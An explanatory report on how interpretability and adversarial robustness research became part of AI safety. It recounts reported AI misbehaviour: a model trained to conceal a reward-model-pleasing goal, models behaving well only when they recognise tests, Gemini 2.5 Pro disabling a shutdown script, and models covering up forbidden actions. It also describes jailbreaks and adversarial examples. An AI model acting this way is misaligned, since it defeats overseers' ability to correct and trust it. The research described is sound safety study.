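# How research programmes become part of AI safety or stay outside it: interpretability, adversarial robustness, formal verification and cooperative AI

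## What does it mean for a research programme to be part of AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. One strand grew out of worry about catastrophe. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces that strand from the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, after which researchers, money and technology companies came in. Other strands, which are older or come from people with different worries, include computer security, software engineering and the study of discrimination by algorithms.

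A research programme is a body of work that lasts for years and has shared problems, methods and people. Advocates have proposed at least four as ways to make AI safe: interpretability, adversarial robustness, formal verification and cooperative AI. As of late 2026, these four relate to the field of AI safety in very different ways.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Its mechanistic branch tries to reverse-engineer the model by working out the steps by which billions of learned numbers turn input into output. By about 2013, researchers with no special interest in AI catastrophe were making pictures of what image-recognition networks respond to. The mechanistic branch formed later that decade and had ties from the start to the community worried about such a catastrophe. Chris Olah, the branch's best-known founder, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,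 an influential early agenda, in 2016.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail. The modern literature dates from 2013, when researchers found that imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. The field developed in machine learning and computer security, outside the community worried about AI risk. Its best-known problem today is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

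Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement, called its specification. Computer scientists have done this for programs since the 1960s, so it is by far the oldest of the four programmes, and it did not grow out of fears about AI. A family of proposals, named guaranteed safe AI in 2024, would apply the method to advanced AI by combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

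Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people with differing goals can reach good joint outcomes. Game theorists had studied such problems for decades, but the programme under this name goes back to an agenda that Allan Dafoe and colleagues published in 2020. At the time, Dafoe led a centre for AI governance at Oxford that was firmly part of the community concerned with catastrophic risk.

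### Where the boundary runs

Nobody has the authority to say what counts as AI safety research, but the label is worth having. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that a discipline's boundaries affect who reads and works with whom, which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to. They also distinguish the concept of AI safety that researchers profess from the one they apply in practice. Many researchers profess a broad concept, but fewer apply it.

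The broad definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, counts as AI safety research any project whose purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI. Work on bias, misinformation and privacy breaches then counts as fully as work on a machine takeover. The narrow definition includes only work on highly capable systems, and in particular on three dangers: misalignment (the system pursues aims its makers did not intend), misuse, and loss of control. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) uses a version of the narrow definition to sort about 69,000 conference papers. Silva criticises this definition but uses it because it determines which risks trigger action under the large AI companies' safety frameworks.

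Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition on two grounds. First, they argue that it explains what the field's accepted topics have in common, while a definition in terms of future catastrophe does not. Most technical safety work experiments on existing models, and questions about their robustness or interpretability arise whatever one thinks about extinction. A language model will produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for much the same reason, which is the text it learned from. Second, they argue that a community that ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that excludes some projects in advance. If work on catastrophe has the most merit, it will rank highest anyway, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it will not.

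The practical argument is the weaker of the two. It assumes that a community without the narrow definition would rank projects well. Actual funders and conferences find it hard to weigh a measurable harm today against an unprecedented one later. A label that reserves some attention for later harms might work better than judging all projects together, if present harms then always take priority. The argument is also about what the concept of AI safety ought to be. The concept that funders and companies act on matters more for explaining why they took up one programme and passed over another, and it is usually closer to the narrow one.

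The choice of definition determines whether whole literatures count as AI safety. Under Silva's rules, adversarial robustness is safety research when the system is a language model or an AI agent, but "reliability" research when it is a narrow vision model, even if the mathematics is identical. Silva classifies research on explanation differently. Work that yields general insight into how models represent or reason is safety research, even if it uses toy models. Explanations meant for the people affected by a decision belong to ethics, and after-the-fact explanations of narrow models belong to reliability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also exclude some work on explanation, despite their broad definition, because helping a rejected loan applicant understand and contest a decision may serve fairness or transparency without reducing future harm.

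In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) take a much broader view of the field. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found adversarial attacks and interpretability among the subjects, and concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older engineering practice. But they searched databases for AI papers containing some form of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", so work on robustness was bound to appear. The review is good evidence that a large body of such work exists and that its authors give safety as a motive, which was a condition for inclusion. It cannot establish whether this work belongs to the same field as research on loss of control.

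Two surveys that classified the same papers show how much the definition of AI safety affects which papers count. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) used a broad definition that includes robustness, verification and all explainability. Silva matched 1,882 papers from that survey's safety category against the narrow scheme, which classified only 27 per cent as safety, 31 per cent as reliability research and 32 per cent as general machine learning. The two schemes agreed on 81 per cent of ethics papers. The difference in definitions doesn't explain the whole gap on safety, because some of the papers classified as general machine learning had only used safety words in another sense.

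Definitions of AI safety differ in which harms they count and which systems they cover, and a definition can be broad on one and narrow on the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes child safety and users' mental health among the harms, but covers only general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes self-driving cars. That restriction has little effect on mechanistic interpretability, which has moved to language models. It excludes much of the past work on adversarial robustness and formal verification, because researchers in both fields often studied narrow systems. Cooperative AI work that aims to avert conflict between AI agents reduces harm on any definition, but a project that aims to capture gains from cooperation looks more like the promotion of human flourishing, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini place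 outside AI safety.

### Four degrees of connection

The boundary of AI safety is unsettled, so people give different answers when asked whether a research programme is part of it. A more informative question is how closely the programme is connected to the field, and there are four degrees of connection.

In the weakest sense, a research programme is part of AI safety if it is named in safety agendas, which are plans that set out what research is needed to prevent serious harm from AI, and why. Burden's history picked out four prominent research directions in 2023: interpretability, two schemes for supervising AI with the help of AI, and a line of mathematical work on agents embedded in their environment. Robustness, verification and cooperation were not on the list, though Burden did not present it as exhaustive. Three years later, the Singapore agenda, with more than 100 contributors from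 13 countries, includes all four programmes covered in this report. But a programme can be named before its methods are much used on frontier systems. In the same agenda, Bengio and colleagues write that quantitative verification is not currently common or practical for these systems, and that researchers have yet to apply techniques for cooperation between agents to them.

A programme is funded as safety work when someone whose purpose is to make AI safe pays for it for that reason. A science agency's grant for verifying aircraft software does not count, though the same theorems might one day also help make AI safe.

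The third degree is for a programme to have staff at frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable models. These staff can work on models that outsiders cannot inspect, and they are close to the people who decide on releases. But a company can employ a research team for years without acting on its results.

The last degree is reliance. A safety decision relies on a method or finding if removing it would change the decision or leave it without adequate support. Not every programme goes through the degrees in order. A company may hire people for a kind of work that no safety funder has ever supported, and a well-funded programme may have nobody working on it inside a company.

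### The removal test

Reliance is the hardest of the four to establish, because a developer may describe many methods in a system card (the document it publishes with a model, reporting capabilities and safety tests) but rely on few of them. The test is whether the developer would have made the same decision without the method.

Before releasing a model, a hypothetical developer must show that the model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. Company policy accepts either that the model cannot give serious help or that its safeguards would stop anyone who asked for it. The developer has three pieces of evidence.

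- In capability tests, specialists set the model the hardest steps of the task, and it failed them.
- White-box analysis, which examines the model's internal activations and not only its answers, turned up no sign that the model had recognised the tests and failed on purpose.
- In jailbreak testing, hired attackers spent several hundred hours on the safeguards and got nothing useful through.

The first ground needs both the capability tests and the white-box analysis. Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier models can already tell when they are being evaluated, and a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability if it may have failed on purpose. The second ground needs only the jailbreak testing.

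| Evidence removed | Model unable to help? | Safeguards hold? | Release still supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shown | Shown | Yes |
| Capability tests | Not shown | Shown | Yes |
| White-box analysis | Not shown | Shown | Yes |
| Jailbreak testing | Shown | Not shown | Yes |
| White-box analysis and jailbreak testing | Not shown | Not shown | No |

No single method here is essential, but the release would lack adequate support if the last two were both removed. When one method can make up for the loss of another, removing each alone doesn't show how much the release relies on them, so it is necessary to remove them in combination too.

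If the company's next model passes the capability tests, the first ground no longer holds. The decision then depends entirely on jailbreak testing, and the white-box analysis could be left out of the system card without changing the decision. If the company instead required both grounds for the original model, the decision would depend on all three methods. Which methods matter to the decision therefore depends on the model's ability and the company's rule, and an outsider who does not know the rule cannot apply the test with much confidence, however long the system card is.

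If a cheaper method would have given the same assurance, removing the more expensive one would not reduce that assurance. This matters particularly for mechanistic interpretability, because Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how far its new techniques can compete with simple baselines. A finding that stops a release counts as much under this test as one that permits it.

### Four candidate explanations

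Some programmes reach the fourth degree and others stall at the first, and sociologists of science are wary of attributing the difference to better arguments. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats new fields as something like social movements, which need organisation to gain prestige and last. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute), lists the conditions Frickel and Gross propose: complaints from high-status insiders, access to resources, places to meet recruits, and a way of framing ideas that suits the audience. Frickel says in the interview that good new ideas are necessary but do not succeed without champions who build alliances.

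Under the persuasive-arguments explanation, a programme advances when people are convinced by its theory of impact, the steps by which the research would reduce harm. This explanation predicts that the written case comes before the grants and hires, that programmes with the most complete case advance furthest, and that support drops when critics refute one of the steps. A programme that stayed marginal despite a detailed and widely respected argument would count against it.

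If funding is what makes a research programme part of AI safety, programmes should grow after they receive safety grants, and those without safety funding should remain outside. A field that developers came to depend on while its funding came from elsewhere would be a damaging counterexample.

A third possibility is that a programme becomes part of AI safety when its members share colleagues and venues with people already in the field. Researchers tend to take up what their colleagues, mentors and workshop acquaintances are doing, and these groups can be insular. Roytburg found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. On this account, an equally useful programme in a distant academic field enters late, probably when particular researchers change jobs.

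The fourth explanation is usefulness to developers. A company adopts methods that solve a problem it already has, on the models it already builds, without too much expense or effort. If so, adoption should follow products and incidents more closely than essays or grants, and methods that require a different kind of AI system should struggle to gain adoption, however strong the case for them.

The concept of boundary objects, from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), helps with this last one. Star and Griesemer studied a natural history museum at Berkeley where professional biologists, amateur collectors and administrators worked together without agreeing on what the work was for. Boundary objects helped make this possible because they were flexible enough to serve each group's needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise. A jailbreak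 is arguably one. An academic can treat it as a failure of robustness, a company as a breach of its usage policy, and someone worried about catastrophe as a sign that training does not fully control a model. A programme that produces such objects could become useful to a developer without first persuading anyone to accept a theory of AI risk.

These causes are hard to separate because funders pay for arguments they find convincing, often from people they know, and companies later hire the people who were funded. Different degrees of connection also may not have the same cause, since a good argument may be enough to get a programme named in an agenda but not to get it used. Four cases cannot establish a general law, and Frickel makes the same point in the interview about case studies in general. But they can rule out some causes, and dates are the best evidence for doing so. If the hires came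 before the grants, the grants did not cause them.

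## How did interpretability become a central part of AI safety?

A small group of people brought interpretability into AI safety years before it had a method that worked on language models. Chris Olah studied image networks at Google Brain until 2018, continued at OpenAI, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. At all three he overlapped with Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and is now Anthropic's chief executive. Mechanistic interpretability therefore had staff at leading AI companies almost from the start.

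### From pictures of neurons to circuits

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and turns it into one number, its activation. Training sets the weights, and nobody chooses what a given neuron will respond to. Feature visualisation is a way to find out. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time to increase a chosen neuron's activation. The resulting picture shows what the neuron responds to most strongly, such as a curve, fur or a wheel. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explained the technique in *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped to found.

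The pictures did not show how the network computed its responses. Olah's group at OpenAI studied this in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), the first of Distill's "Circuits" articles, Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced the weights from neuron to neuron. One neuron that detects cars, for instance, takes input from neurons that detect windows and wheels, and the weights raise its activation when the windows are above and the wheels below. Such a group of neurons, with the weights that connect them, is called a circuit. *Zoom In* proposed that networks in general consist of meaningful features joined into circuits, and speculated that the same features and circuits recur in different networks.

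At Anthropic the group turned to transformers, the networks behind language models. Its first long paper, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2021, compared reverse-engineering a transformer to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the paper's safety rationale: developers and users still discover harmful capabilities in large models years after training, and reverse-engineering might explain these problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

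The written case for interpretability as safety research came after the work was under way. In 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published a summary of Olah's views, including the hope of catching dangerous models by inspecting them before release. By then Olah had been visualising neural networks for about four years and had already changed companies once. This order of events does not fit the explanation that persuasive arguments bring a programme into AI safety. Olah may well have been convinced privately much earlier, since he was writing about AI accidents in 2016, but colleagues who knew him did not need a published argument to hire him.

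### The larger field that stayed outside

Explainable AI was older and much larger. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced a programme under that name in 2016, and Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, one of the field's best-known tools, the same year. If a model rejects a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's decision on each, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model on similar cases. The weights show the applicant which entries mattered. Saliency maps do something similar for images by highlighting the pixels that most affect the label.

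These tools explain a single output to someone who has to accept it or take responsibility for it. LIME does this without examining the model's internals. Someone who fears that a model has a hidden aim needs to know about the computation itself, including what it would do on inputs that nobody has tried. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues also cast doubt on the quality of some popular saliency methods. When they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, these methods still produced much the same map, so the map could not have been showing what the network had learned.

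Some academics have since complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work. The newcomers did adopt one academic tool, the linear probe, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2016. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, records the activations, and finds the weighted sum of them that best separates the two labels. Probes take little compute and are unglamorous, and for years the mechanistic branch worked mostly on other methods.

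### Mixed neurons and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can understand a circuit only if they can tell what its neurons represent. InceptionV1 had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and language models seemed to be full of such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. A network may need to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, but any one passage of text involves only a few of them. The network can therefore represent each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction, and these patterns can overlap. For example, Hebrew and DNA sequences rarely appear together, so overlap between their patterns causes few errors. Because each neuron takes part in many patterns, its activity makes little sense on its own.

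Anthropic first tried changing the network itself by giving it a new activation function. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a 2022 summary, this raised from 35 to 60 per cent the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis, possibly by hiding other concepts more deeply. The next approach left the network unchanged and trained a second, much simpler one, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the original network's activations. The sparse autoencoder works in four steps.

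1. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text and records the activations of one layer. For each word or word fragment this gives a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, whose entries are the activations of the new "features". It computes a weighted sum for each feature, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to how active the features are, which gives x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ (plus a constant, omitted here).
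4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce the loss L, averaged over all the recorded activations.

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between each neuron's original and rebuilt activation, summed over the layer. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations of all the features. The researcher chooses λ, a positive number that sets how much accuracy to trade for lower feature activity. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

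A simple example is a layer with two neurons and an autoencoder with three features. The DNA feature has direction (1, 0), the Hebrew feature (0, 1) and the legal-language feature (0.6, 0.8), so each neuron responds to two of the three subjects. A passage from a contract produces the activations (3, 4). With λ = 0.1, the autoencoder could describe these activations in several ways.

| Description | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
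|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA at 3, Hebrew at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Legal language at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legal language at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, but the penalty is lower for the one with a single active feature, which is also the right one. The third row shows a defect, because the description with the lowest loss slightly understates how active the feature is. Later designs avoid this by penalising the number of active features, or by keeping only the k largest activations. A subtler defect is feature absorption. If a feature for "snake" is already active, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by including "begins with s" in it, and the general feature for words beginning with s then fails to fire on that word. Nothing in the loss requires the features to be the ones the model uses.

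Even so, the early results were striking. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who did not know which was which found the features far easier to interpret than the neurons. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strongly activated that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. That year Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

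### The case for safety, and a game to test it

Amodei gave the best-known statement of interpretability's theory of impact in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped for a tool like a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

Such a scan could reduce harm by catching a model deceiving someone, by uncovering a goal that the model conceals, or by giving assurance that a model has no such goal. A method can catch a deception by finding one informative signal, but to give assurance it has to rule out deception anywhere in the model. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that people should not expect any field of safety to provide that kind of confidence. Wiblin suggested that this was because, even if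 researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, the deception could be in the rest.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second use directly. They gave a model the secret goal of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model generalised to exploiting biases that they had never rewarded it for exploiting, and it did not reveal its goal when asked.

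Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and they found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

The result is encouraging but is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. The failed team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game does not show which of the two mattered. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, praises the experiment but points out that the training data included some obviously suspicious documents, and that some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. A real hidden goal might emerge from training without any document that describes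 it.

### Critics of the theory of impact

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, had attacked the whole theory two years earlier in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), which rejected nearly all the proposed routes from interpretability to safety. He argued that auditing a model for deception was out of reach, partly because deception could arise from the model's interactions with its surroundings rather than from any one component that a researcher could find. Other measures against deception seemed to him to take less effort. He also argued that interpretability might do harm, by helping to make models more capable or by giving developers a false sense of control, and that too many junior researchers were choosing it over other work.

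Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to the method of mechanistic interpretability more than to its goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems like brains or the weather, and that an explanation short enough for a person to understand probably cannot capture a terabyte-sized model. They favour a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across the whole network. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an agenda he co-wrote in 2021, for the same reason, but the omission did not slow the programme down.

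Nanda's main reply, in his interview with Wiblin, is that a method that detects deception with only medium reliability would still be very valuable as one safeguard among several. In response to the argument from complexity, Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that a network has some legible structure that drives its most important behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers can do a lot with the legible structure while ignoring the rest. Both replies are reasonable, but they justify using interpretability only to detect problems, which means giving up on using it to establish that a model is safe. Wiblin summarised the most ambitious version of the programme as "probably dead".

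### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If a sparse autoencoder finds a model's own concepts, it should help with practical tasks. Google DeepMind's team tested this in early 2025 on a task that clearly matters to a company, recognising harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguises them.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the prompts were decoys, such as a harmless request to put a harmful text into capitals. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the new prompts, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less affected by chance patterns in the training data.

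A plain linear probe was nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than the plain probe, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to harmful intent. The autoencoder's one success was in exposing flaws in the data, such as differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected these flaws before making the comparison, and the linear probes might have done less well otherwise.

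A result on one task could be a fluke, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task they simulated a practitioner who chose whichever method did best on a validation set, first from five ordinary methods and then with autoencoder probes added. The practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding the probes didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced either, although interpretable features ought to have helped most there. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalled being "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared whenever they found a stronger baseline.

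Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But the researchers had invested heavily in the method and wanted it to succeed, which makes the result more credible. Other researchers later challenged the underlying assumption. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Autoencoders may do better on real activations, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

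The comparison with probes is limited because a probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher must already know which concept to look for. Nanda (2025) reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but perform worse than simple methods once the concept is known. The auditing game required researchers to find an unknown concept, while detecting harmful requests involved a known one.

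### The pragmatic turn

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable task on today's models as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say this is no longer mechanistic interpretability. They want to include any work that uses a model's internals or aims to understand the model, and some of that work doesn't require the internals.

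Nanda, Engels and colleagues take their leading example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda and colleagues name a possible confounder, which is that the subtracted direction might contain something that makes a model behave badly, but they doubt that this happened here.

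In a second example, researchers explained a model's behaviour without needing access to its internals. In an experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

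Google DeepMind kept the programme even though the researchers themselves reported that a step in the argument for it had failed. The team changed its goals but kept its skills and its place in the company. The explanation based on persuasive arguments predicts that support would have fallen. The outcome fits the explanation based on usefulness to developers better, because knowing how to read and alter activations had become valuable for problems the company already had.

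The researcher Richard Ngo objected to the change in a comment on the post. He argued that demanding a route to impact in advance steers people away from the deepest discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have met such a demand. The post concedes that undirected research sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs, and notes that the team disagreed about this. But its argument is about what the next researcher to join should do, and it judges that curiosity already attracts more people to undirected research than the results justify, which is hard to check.

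Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao and colleagues had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were small enough to understand in detail, but such models are very expensive to train for what they can do. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, likewise held to the goal of understanding precisely how networks compute in *On Optimism for Interpretability*.

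### Back to neurons

The ambitious programme then gained unexpected support. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed unreadable, but in 2026 several groups questioned that assumption. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traced circuits using neurons alone.

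Cammarata, who had worked on the original circuits with Olah and is now at Goodfire, went further in October. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that the field misread its founding evidence. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons, and the researchers thought the network was storing one concept inside others. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads the combination back out. He also finds that the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron had made sense, had ordinary design faults. In an improved architecture of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

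Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures in language models come from growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Neurons in these models can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He says this figure is preliminary and depends on where one sets the threshold. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools explain part of the change, and so does a broader idea of what counts as one job.

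His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others made firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied a model made up of many "expert" blocks, only a few of which are active at a time. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was easy because the alternative was random text.

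The strongest challenge so far concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The two sets of findings are compatible, because each neuron may be readable while the whole computation remains far too large for a person to follow, which is close to Hendrycks's objection. Cammarata's answer is to have AI agents run the experiments in bulk, but it is too early to know whether their findings will together give people an understanding they can use.

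Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view of single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron makes the same contribution each time, though it looks mixed when judged by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

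*Part 2* of their study also tested neurons on safety tasks and found that they detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly performed worse than trained probes. However, neurons need no extra training, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted in models.

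Anthropic still did not return to the original goal of understanding networks fully. On 3 December 2026, ten days after those posts, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had moved away from that long-term plan. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Lindsey's reasons come from problems Anthropic already has. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is also much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a method that takes as little effort as the one that settled the Gemini shutdown case may soon reveal much less.

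## Why did adversarial robustness, a large academic field, join AI safety late?

Adversarial robustness had many methods, unlike interpretability in its early years. By the early 2020s the field had a precisely defined mathematical problem, standard tests and thousands of papers, but most people who worried about AI catastrophe left it to academics.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is an early paper in both interpretability and adversarial robustness. It reported two surprising findings about networks that recognise digits and photographs. First, random combinations of neurons seemed to have as clear a meaning as single neurons, which interpretability researchers were still debating in 2026. Second, a change too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image.

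### Why small changes have large effects

Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network had labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the label. They found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise did much less damage. A classifier was still right about half the time when noise made handwritten digits hard to read, but it was never right when the digits had far fainter changes chosen to mislead it.

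The altered images, known as adversarial examples, also fooled networks they were not made for. In one set of tests on digits, other networks misclassified between 2 and 87 per cent of them, depending on which network the images were made for and which was tested. The flaw was therefore not limited to one training run, and an attacker might not need access to the target network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that works even for the simplest classifier, a linear one. It multiplies each input x (the brightness of a pixel, say) by a weight w and adds up the results:

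score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker who wants to raise the score may change each input by at most ε. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the four weights are 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, their absolute values add up to 1. With an ε of 0.01, the attacker can then shift the score by at most 0.01. An image has many more inputs, and the sum grows with each one. In the table, ε is still 0.01 and every weight has an absolute value of 0.1.

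| Number of inputs | Largest possible shift | Typical shift from random changes of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If the classifier answers "cat" to any score above 0 and a photograph scores 3, an attacker with 100 inputs to alter cannot change the answer. An attacker with 10,000 inputs can change it easily, though random noise of the same strength would almost never do so.

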